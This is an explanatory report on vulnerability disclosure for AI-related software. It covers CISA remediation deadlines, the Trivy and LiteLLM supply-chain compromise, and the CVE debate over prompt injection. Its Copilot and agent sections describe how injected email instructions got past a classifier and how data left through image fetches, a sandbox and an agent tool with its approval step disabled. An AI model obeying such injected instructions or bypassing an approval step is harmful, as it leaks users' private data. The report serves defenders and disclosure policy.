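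Agencies may also struggle to find the answers. CISA says it publishes three of the four answers for every CVE ID, leaving agencies to determine only whether their own systems are exposed. But *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found the necessary ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Garrity, who wrote it, works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings.

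Meeting the deadlines will require a large change in practice. Paubox reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to do so. The directive allows less urgent fixes to be postponed, which frees time for the urgent ones. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

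Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines, though CISA had already used the directive in August to set a three-day deadline for CVE-2026-9198. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers the same date to adopt matching rules. Other private companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to.

### The European duty to report attacks

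The US directive applies to organisations that use software, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

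This could reveal attacks sooner than the KEV catalog does, because the manufacturer has to report as soon as it has reliable evidence. But the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used on a system without the owner's permission. An attack on a honeypot may not count, since the owner set it up to be attacked. If it doesn't, no one would have had to report the Langflow flaw on the basis of Sysdig's findings alone.

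A company that sells a version of Langflow or LiteLLM in the EU has to report attacks on it, but volunteers who give their code away outside any business do not. Organisations that support open-source projects over the long term have lighter obligations. The KEV listings above all date from before 11 September, so they can't show how well the reporting duty works.

### How much an advisory should reveal

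Sysdig argues that detailed advisories now serve as instructions for attackers. The LMDeploy advisory named the faulty file and the input that triggered the flaw, and included sample code. Sysdig says that anyone could give this text to a language model and ask for an exploit. That is plausible, but Sysdig doesn't show that the LMDeploy attacker did so, and a skilled person could have written the attacker's requests by hand.

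Defenders need many of the same details as attackers. A company that can't update Langflow immediately can block the endpoint for public flows, as Sysdig recommends, but only if it knows which endpoint is faulty. Investigators also need to know which requests to look for in old logs. For CVE-2026-33017, the details that help defenders block the attack are almost all an attacker needs to carry it out.

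Leaving out these details probably wouldn't delay attacks on open-source products by much, because attackers can read the fix itself, as they could with Ollama's. Wiz warns that attackers often start exploiting a flaw when its fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE ID.

A better compromise is to publish the affected versions, the fix and any workaround at once, but hold back sample attack code for a week or two. Maintainers should also release the fixed version before the advisory, and send the advisory to the main databases the day they publish it. LMDeploy's advisory was on its project page for three days before it reached GitHub's main database, where many more defenders would have seen it.

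## Poisoned packages: the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The LiteLLM flaws described so far were mistakes by its own developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two new versions of LiteLLM containing their own code, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. The attackers had probably obtained the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for known flaws.

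### From the scanner to the gateway

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Many projects run it in their build systems, which automatically test new code and publish releases. These systems often hold the credentials for publishing, so an attacker who controls the scanner may be able to steal them.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The replacement took a few days, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), which reproduces Trivy's advisory, and during that time the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

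On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two GitHub Actions, trivy-action and setup-trivy, which are ready-made steps that other projects use to install and run Trivy. Projects usually refer to such a step by a tag, a label like 0.34.0 that points to a saved version of the code. Anyone who controls the repository can point a tag at different code. The attackers pointed 76 of the 77 trivy-action tags and all seven setup-trivy tags at malicious code. Projects using those tags ran the malicious code at their next scan, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

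The attackers copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto their changes to trivy-action. Their code ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's own build machines, the malicious code searched the build program's memory for secrets.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describe three weaknesses that let the attack spread. LiteLLM's build system didn't require a fixed version of Trivy, ran the Trivy scan in the same environment as the release, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials. LiteLLM used CircleCI instead of GitHub's build service, so the compromised copy was probably the Trivy program itself and not one of the GitHub steps.

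### Two malicious versions in 13 minutes

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where Python's installer, pip, gets packages. Thirteen minutes later, they uploaded version 1.82.8. The Trivy times below come from Docker Scout, and the LiteLLM duration comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Malicious release | Online from (UTC) | Time online |
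|---|---|---|
| trivy-action tags | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy tags | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 (container images) | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, a Python settings file that can contain code. Python runs that code every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

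LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that LiteLLM's developers didn't own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets as targets. On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware also tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

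A bug in the malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch, the AI company that first reported the attack, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how a plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency on an engineer's machine. The `.pth` file started another Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. When users discussed the malware on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the thread and the project owner's account closed it, which suggests that the attackers controlled that account too.

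Accounts of the attack's scale differ. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes before it quarantined the package. LiteLLM's developers say the versions were online for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. If either shorter time were right, PyPI would have quarantined the package before receiving its first report, which came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's times are probably more reliable, since it carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM's developers themselves advise anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check their machines.

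The number of victims is unknown. Download counts don't show it, because one company's build system may download a package many times, and 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway. FutureSearch counts 23,142 pip installations of 1.82.8 as infected because it says the `.pth` file ran during installation. But Python is normally already running when pip installs the file, so in a simple installation the malware would run the next time Python started. This delay makes little difference to most users, who install a package to run it.

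Evidence of later harm is also limited. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) says Germany's cybersecurity agency had received reports of several compromises related to the Trivy attack but believed no data had been taken. That assessment came within days of the attack, and stolen keys work until someone replaces them. According to the security company NopalCyber (2026), the FBI warned in July that attackers would probably use the credentials well after the original break-ins.

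### Three ways into a trusted package

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. The LiteLLM attackers instead used stolen credentials to add malware to a package that people already trusted.

In December 2022, an attacker registered the unclaimed name `torchtriton` on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. PyTorch's nightly builds, daily test versions of the framework, needed a package of the same name that PyTorch kept on its own server, but pip installed the attacker's package instead. The malicious package collected files from users' home directories, including SSH keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and took over the old name on PyPI.

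In December 2024, an attacker got into the build system of Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models. The attacker proposed a change to the code from a branch whose name contained a command, and the build system ran the command while handling the name. The next two releases contained a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the public source code. Two more malicious releases followed, uploaded with a stolen PyPI token. PyPI now warns maintainers about build steps that outsiders can trigger with text they control.

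### Why machine learning projects are exposed

The FutureSearch engineer got LiteLLM through a plugin, without choosing to install it. Many AI tools include LiteLLM because it connects them to any model provider. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, of which 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Most of these specified only a minimum version, such as "1.80 or later", and pip normally installs the newest version that fits.

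Companies' own installations were often just as open. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, the expected number of installations during the attack was

152 minutes × 1,700 = 258,400

so the 119,000 malicious downloads were about 46% of the total. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations were not pinned, meaning that they didn't specify an exact version.

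The machines involved are also valuable targets. Besides the provider keys on LiteLLM servers, attackers may find passwords for rented GPUs and private datasets on an ML developer's laptop. The malware in the Trivy attack contained the name of TeamPCP, a group that Aqua Security says had previously attacked exposed Ray dashboards. Someone else could have used the name to mislead investigators, but the methods were similar to those in the group's earlier attacks.

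Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined how well ML projects manage ordinary flaws in their dependencies. They collected the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models and found 482 packages, 94 of which came with Python. They matched the packages with 890 known vulnerabilities in a database run by the security company Snyk.

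Of the 52 projects, 33 had a file specifying their dependencies, and 25 of those 33 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Only nine projects had merged any security-related changes. They merged 100 in total, 79 of which updated a dependency. The median delay between the release of a fixed version and the update was 11 days.

The 75.8% figure probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues did not check whether a project used the faulty part of a package. They also counted a range such as "4.0 or later" as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw, even though pip would normally install the newest one. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities.

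A project that specifies exact versions of its dependencies and never changes them is safe from a malicious new release, but it keeps every flaw in the old ones. Liu and colleagues found known flaws in 19.8% of the exact versions that projects specified. The code model StarCoder, for example, required a vulnerable version of the Transformers library, 4.28.1.

### Whether a malicious release should have a CVE ID

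The CVE programme has debated for years whether malicious packages should receive CVE IDs. MITRE (2018) archives a message to the CVE Board about a growing number of IDs for such packages, including `active-support`, a Ruby package that appeared to imitate the genuine `activesupport`. In the CVE Program's *CVE IDs for malware* (2021), Pascal Meunier argued that the programme lacked the resources to judge what was malware and gained nothing by refusing an ID to someone who wanted one. The current rules are a compromise that bars CVE IDs for malware except where attackers have altered a legitimate product.

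Trivy fits that exception. GitHub assigned CVE-2026-33634 to the compromise and published the record, the CVE Program's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), on 23 March, four days after the attack. The ID allowed CISA to add the compromise to its KEV catalog on 26 March and give federal agencies until 9 April to deal with it.

But installing a fixed version, the usual response to a CVE record, isn't enough here. Suppose a build machine installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:00, finished its work in five minutes and was deleted. A vulnerability scanner would find nothing the next morning, yet the attackers might have all the keys that machine held. The company would have to search its old build logs and replace every exposed key. For this reason, CISA tells agencies to follow the supplier's additional guidance in its entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026).

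The standard scores also make little sense for such a record. Docker Scout lists an EPSS estimate of 29% for future exploitation of the Trivy compromise, but the attack had already happened, and the official sources no longer offered the malicious files.

The record also combines several attacks. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) covers Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx, a communications package that attackers poisoned in the same way. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an automatic conversion of the record, includes LiteLLM's bad version numbers without connecting them to LiteLLM. It also marks Trivy versions before 0.35.0 as affected, although that number belongs to trivy-action. The malicious Trivy release was 0.69.4, so a scanner relying on this data could miss it and flag harmless older versions.

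Separate IDs would have avoided some of this confusion. When an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, another AI package, in May 2026, that version got its own ID, CVE-2026-45758. But CIRCL's *CWE-506* dates the record to 5 June, 25 days after the attack. PyPI had quarantined the package soon after researchers spotted it, about two hours after its release.

The OSV database has a type of record better suited to malicious packages. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains that these records have IDs beginning with "MAL-" and use the same format as vulnerability records, so existing scanners can read them. Nobody has to decide whether malware counts as a vulnerability. LiteLLM's entry, PYSEC-2026-2, is linked to MAL-2026-2144 and appeared less than six hours after the first malicious upload. It lists the two malicious versions and no fixed version,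 and includes instructions to isolate the machine and replace its credentials.

A MAL record seems the better first alert, with a CVE ID added when a widely used product is affected and agencies need a KEV deadline. Both records would be more useful with a standard field for the hours when the malicious version was available, since investigators need those times to search their logs.

### What would have stopped the attacks

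Pinned hashes would have protected most companies from the LiteLLM attack. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and a lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses. If the lock file dates from before the attack, the installer will reject a newer release or an altered copy of the old one. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies. But a lock file protects only the project that uses it, so someone who installs that project as a library still gets whatever versions its published requirements allow.

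Projects could also have pinned trivy-action to the hash of a saved state of the code instead of a movable tag. But versions of trivy-action from before April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so a project that had pinned one of those by hash could still run malicious code.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions. But a cooldown can also delay security fixes, and attackers tried to exploit Langflow within 20 hours, so some update tools skip the cooldown for security updates. A cooldown also depends on someone else finding the malware first. If everyone had waited, no machine at FutureSearch would have crashed, and detection would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

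Signed provenance is a cryptographic record of where and how a release was built. PyPI offers it through Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, and it would at least have removed the token that the attackers stole. But LiteLLM couldn't simply have switched it on, because it used CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as a supported build service. Its developers have since moved towards publishing through GitHub.

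Provenance would have done less against the Trivy attack. The attackers built version 0.69.4 with Trivy's own release system, so a provenance record would have shown the expected source. Trivy's advisory tells users who verify an older copy to check that the signature is valid and dates from before the attack. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases also came from the project's real build system.

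A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the packages in a product, could have helped companies quickly find out whether they had LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, including copies installed by other packages. It wouldn't have blocked any of these attacks. An SBOM also usually covers the finished product and not the tools used to build it, so LiteLLM's SBOM probably wouldn't have listed Trivy.

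## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a prompt injection with a CVE ID

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's private data by emailing an employee. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so a company can't search its build logs for the flaw and replace the exposed keys, as it can with a poisoned copy of LiteLLM. The email used prompt injection, and the CVE programme is still deciding when a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability.

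### From an email to a leak

To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches that person's work mailbox, files and chats and puts the most relevant passages into the model's input. Those passages can include text from a stranger's email.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim used this. They wrote a long email with sections on topics such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each section, so a question about any of these topics could lead Copilot to retrieve the email. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address that belonged to the attacker.

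Microsoft had a classifier that was supposed to block such emails. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. They also asked the reader not to refer to the email, so Copilot's answer wouldn't reveal where the instructions came from.

The attacker still had to get the data out of Copilot. Copilot shows its answers in a web page, and a browser automatically requests any image in a page from the image's address. If that address contains a secret, whoever runs the site receives it. Microsoft removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The page also accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request, so the browser could reach the attacker's site through Teams.

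The employee had to ask Copilot a question but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Removing the click was the attack's main advance. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, fixed in July 2024, in which Copilot hid inbox data in a link that the employee had to click. Willison (2025) had seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this the first known prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use, which seems too strong, since the theft was a researchers' demonstration and similar ones came earlier.

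### The model's part and the application's part

| Step | Where it happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the model's input next to private files | Application | Keeping outside mail separate |
| The classifier lets the email through | Application | Nothing reliable |
| The model follows the email's instructions | Model | Nothing reliable |
| The filter leaves the image in the answer | Application | Recognising every way of writing an image |
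| Teams fetches the attacker's address | Application | Refusing outside addresses |

The model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, was responsible for only one of the five steps, but the attack depended on it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it. An operating system can prevent this with a check in its code. Copilot instead relied largely on the model to determine from the wording which text to treat as instructions, and the email was worded like ordinary office business.

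The last two steps are conventional software flaws, and fixing either would have stopped this version of the attack.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the NVD gave it 7.5, according to the copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025). Microsoft decided that the damage crossed into a separately controlled part of the system, which by itself would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It also decided that an attacker could alter some data, which raises the score to 9.3.

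Both scores are based on a rating of "none" for user interaction. That rating is debatable, because nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot a question. If Microsoft had rated interaction as "required", its score would have been 8.2.

Reddy and Gujral date Aim's report to January 2025, the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June, after every customer had the fix. Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Microsoft is best placed to know, because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but outsiders can't check its claim.

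### What the ID does when there is nothing to install

The CVE record gives the affected version as a dash and lists no fixed version, so a scanner that matched the product's name would flag every Copilot customer indefinitely. As with the Trivy compromise, the EPSS estimate makes little sense. In November 2026 it was 7.2%, higher than the estimates for about 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier.

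The CVE Program still has a reason to want such records. Under its rules, CNAs are to disclose a flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. EchoLeak meets the first condition and arguably the second. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let customers block the attack, but they can limit which files Copilot may search, and a history of flaws with CVE IDs helps them decide how strict to be.

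Microsoft's one-sentence description does not give the dates between which the service was vulnerable. The record would be more useful if it included them, because a company could then search its old mail for suspicious messages from that period.

OpenAI, by contrast, generally assigns CVE IDs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and other problems with model behaviour.

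ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, would probably get no ID under this policy. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to find private data in a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. OpenAI's servers made the request, so the victim's employer might have found no trace in its own logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of real victims.

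OpenAI's policy keeps vulnerability scanners free of entries that nobody can patch. But Microsoft's practice seems better, because a company deciding whether to connect its mailboxes to ChatGPT has as much reason to know about ShadowLeak as a Copilot customer has to know about EchoLeak.

OpenAI's policy also fits the CVE rules poorly, because they forbid basing the decision to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, whether cloud services or AI. The word "generally" in the policy leaves room for exceptions, which may keep it within the rules. Researchers also have another option, because the decision passes to a Root when a supplier refuses to assign an ID to a public flaw. OpenAI's policy could count as a refusal in advance.

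### The rules now forming

In October 2025 the CVE Board discussed a draft playbook by the programme's AI Working Group. The draft gives organisations that release AI products advice on which flaws should have CVE IDs, and it covers prompt injection and unsafe deserialization. The group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models. The Board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version appears to be public.

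In *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller reports that the group concluded early on that an injection that only gets past a detector generally shouldn't have a CVE ID, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions can.

The August 2026 version of the CVE rules supports the same conclusion. Under it, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Fooling Microsoft's email classifier therefore wouldn't be enough for a CVE ID. But the link filter had a specific flaw that a programmer could correct, since it overlooked a documented way of writing links.

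Prompt injection also has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the CWE list of flaw types. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and the AI Working Group commented on it before publication, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The entry covers products that put outside data into a prompt in a way that the model can't tell it from the developer's instructions.

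GitLab used this type for CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, which has a score of 6.4, partly because GitLab decided that the attack did need user interaction. Many companies run GitLab on their own servers, so the record can serve the usual purpose of a CVE record, which is to list the affected versions and the fixed ones that customers should install (17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later).

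GitLab published that record in February 2025, four months before EchoLeak's. Microsoft nevertheless filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a broad category for injection flaws. Someone who counts prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 will therefore miss EchoLeak, the best-known one.

### NVIDIA's case for numbering only the software

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers that does what its training made it do, and that the vulnerability almost always lies in the software around it. It proposes two questions for anyone who wants to give a model a CVE ID:

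1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. Its main exception is a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned.

NVIDIA compares models to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, the application passes them on, and the database runs them as designed. Nobody assigns the database a CVE ID for this, because the application should have kept the user's text separate from its own commands.

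The comparison fails at that last step. An application can send a database the command first and the visitor's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. An application can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them, as Reddy and Gujral suggest, but the model may still follow those instructions.

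This matters under the CVE rules for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own ID; otherwise, a single ID must cover all the products. A critic of NVIDIA could argue that no assistant can safely read strangers' mail with today's models, and that the single ID therefore belongs to the model.

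NVIDIA could answer that there is a secure way to use the model. Willison identifies three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way for data to get out. An application that removes any one of them is safe from it. But an assistant that can't read outside mail, or can't use private files while doing so, loses much of its purpose. It is a matter of judgement whether such a limited assistant still counts as a way of using the model. Under the rules, CNAs that are uncertain should give each product its own ID, which is the result NVIDIA wants.

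NVIDIA's second question is also hard to dismiss. A single CVE ID for the fact that language models sometimes follow injected instructions would apply to nearly every AI assistant and have no fixed version. Defenders would learn nothing from the alert, and CWE-1427 already covers the general problem.

NVIDIA therefore seems right about where the IDs should go. Its first question is less convincing, because developers intend a model like Copilot's to follow its user's instructions and not those in a stranger's email. Following the email is therefore a failure of the model's intended function, even if nobody knows how to fix it.

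### Three inputs under these rules

| Input | Likely to get an ID? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that produces forbidden text | No | The user gains no access to anyone's data or systems |
| An injection that leaks private data | Usually, if the supplier numbers hosted flaws or customers install the product | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it |
| An injection that runs a command | Yes, if the product was supposed to prevent it | The attacker gains control of a machine |

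A user who gets a chatbot to write forbidden insults breaks the developer's content rules but leaks no secret and changes no system. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are not to count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability, and OpenAI explicitly excludes this case. A supplier could still declare that its content rules are a security policy, and other CNAs should then normally accept its judgement. If the forbidden text were another customer's conversation, the jailbreak would leak private data.

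EchoLeak and GitLab's flaw are both examples of the second input. The harm is the same whether the product is hosted or installed, but the chance of getting a CVE ID differs because suppliers set different policies for their own servers.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package that gives AI agents abilities such as running code, is an example of the third. One of its tools requires a person's approval before it runs Python. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2026-78379, in which a crafted prompt made the agent call that tool through a second tool, with a setting that turned off the approval step. The attacker could then run any Python code on the agent's machine. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The model made the call, but the package should have rejected the setting, and a programmer could add that check.

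If the owner has turned off the permission prompt and the agent then obeys a malicious web page, CNAs would probably not assign a CVE ID, because they should not count a well-documented settings change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. The owner would still face the same danger as before the fix.

### One exit closed and others found

Microsoft's repairs to EchoLeak mainly closed a way out for the data. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict its use of external communications. The model could still follow instructions in an email, and researchers kept finding new exits:

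| Flaw | CVE ID | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Image fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Image fetched through Bing | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-124132 | Link inside a document that Copilot wrote | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-124115 | Image fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

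Other data leaks in Copilot have also received CVE IDs. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes CVE-2026-24299, in which one way to extract data was through Copilot's preview of web content. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CVE-2026-24301.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot's search page treated text in its own web address as a prompt. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft site and didn't need an email in the victim's inbox, though the victim had to click the link. Microsoft had a filter that made images in the answer harmless, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model produced it, so it requested the image before the filter ran. Bing, an approved site, then fetched the attacker's address for its image search.

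The researchers who found EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. They used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. ReLeak used much the same trick that worked in early 2025. Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), explains that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement.

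Two of the three ReLeak exits relied on Microsoft services that fetch web addresses, as EchoLeak had. One was Bing again, perhaps because Microsoft had closed only the route that SearchLeak used. The third exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, but the researchers got data out anyway. This is the clearest software flaw of the three because it contradicts the documented behavior. Cato knew of no affected customers.

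Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the last fix took between 87 and 109 days. When the findings came out, only the sandbox flaw had a public CVE record, with a score of 8.6. The other two IDs were still reserved, although Microsoft had fixed both flaws more than two weeks earlier. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should publish the record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made the ID public.

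ReLeak has three IDs because Microsoft could fix each data leak route separately, and the CVE rules give separate IDs to flaws that can be fixed independently. The routes share a cause, which is that the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. That cause has no ID because nobody can fix it with a patch. Copilot's CVE records are therefore a fair list of the leak routes Microsoft has closed, but they don't show how many remain.

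A broader fix would limit what Copilot can do after it reads text from outside the company. For example, it could refuse to load images, run code or create files containing links until the user starts a new conversation. This wouldn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it would have to cover every service that can fetch a URL. It would also annoy people who want Copilot to turn a customer's email into a report, which may be why Microsoft has mostly blocked the ways data can leak one at a time.

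## Flaws in the model itself: reporting and repair

Microsoft fixed each data leak in Copilot by changing code, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email has no CVE ID. Some organizations have tried to record weaknesses in models themselves. In March 2020 MITRE published a CVE record for the copying of one company's email classifier, and CERT/CC published a note on a weakness shared by a class of models. Researchers have since proposed separate systems for reporting such flaws, partly because some software disclosure practices, such as naming a fixed version, don't suit trained models.

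### Two notices from March 2020

Proofpoint's email filter scored incoming email and wrote the scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an attacker who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the classifier. The attacker could then study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that earn good scores. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, call this the first CVE ID for a problem caused by a machine learning model. They add that the attack is laborious because training the copy requires many good and bad emails with their scores.

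Administrators would have found no instructions in the record for CVE-2019-20634. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* has "n/a" in the supplier, product and version fields, although its description names Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", a date instead of a version number. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists no solution or workaround. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives a low severity score of 3.7. For instructions, administrators would have had to follow the links to Proofpoint's own advisories.

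Cattell and colleagues report that the mitigation limited the information the product gave out, so even this repair changed the software around the model, not the model itself. An attacker who had already built a copy could keep it, though the copy would probably become less accurate as Proofpoint retrained the filter.

CERT/CC had published its note, VU#425163, 11 days earlier. It covers neural networks that sort inputs into classes and that developers trained by gradient descent, a common method that adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce errors. Suppose a trained model *f* puts an input *x* in class *y*. An attacker can find a second input *x′* such that

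the difference between *x* and *x′* is less than ε, but *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

where ε is a small limit and *y′* is a different class. If *x* is a photo, a person might see no difference between the two. Finding *x′* took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time in the cases CERT/CC knew of. In one demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

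CERT/CC asked developers to use adversarial training, which means adding such altered inputs to the training data, and then to test the model against known attacks. It also asked for ordinary defence in depth, so that other safeguards protect the system when the model is wrong. CERT/CC warned that adversarial training makes attacks much harder but can't guarantee that the model is safe.

The note lists no suppliers, and CERT/CC didn't notify any. Its severity score is 0, apparently because every field in the scoring form is blank. A developer could act on the advice, but the note didn't show customers which products needed it. Customers knew which product the Proofpoint record covered, but there was nothing for them to do.

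Opinions differ on how much adversarial examples matter. Cattell and colleagues describe them as a low priority for many people, because simple steps such as compressing a picture can defeat them. CERT/CC says such defences fail once the attacker knows about them. Both may be right, since compression could stop a ready-made adversarial picture from the internet but still fail against an attacker who tests each attempt on a compressed copy.

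### What a repair does to a learned behaviour

One of TensorFlow's functions used to accept class numbers outside the vocabulary. The developers fixed it by adding a range check, so every such number now produces an error. A tester can confirm this in a minute.

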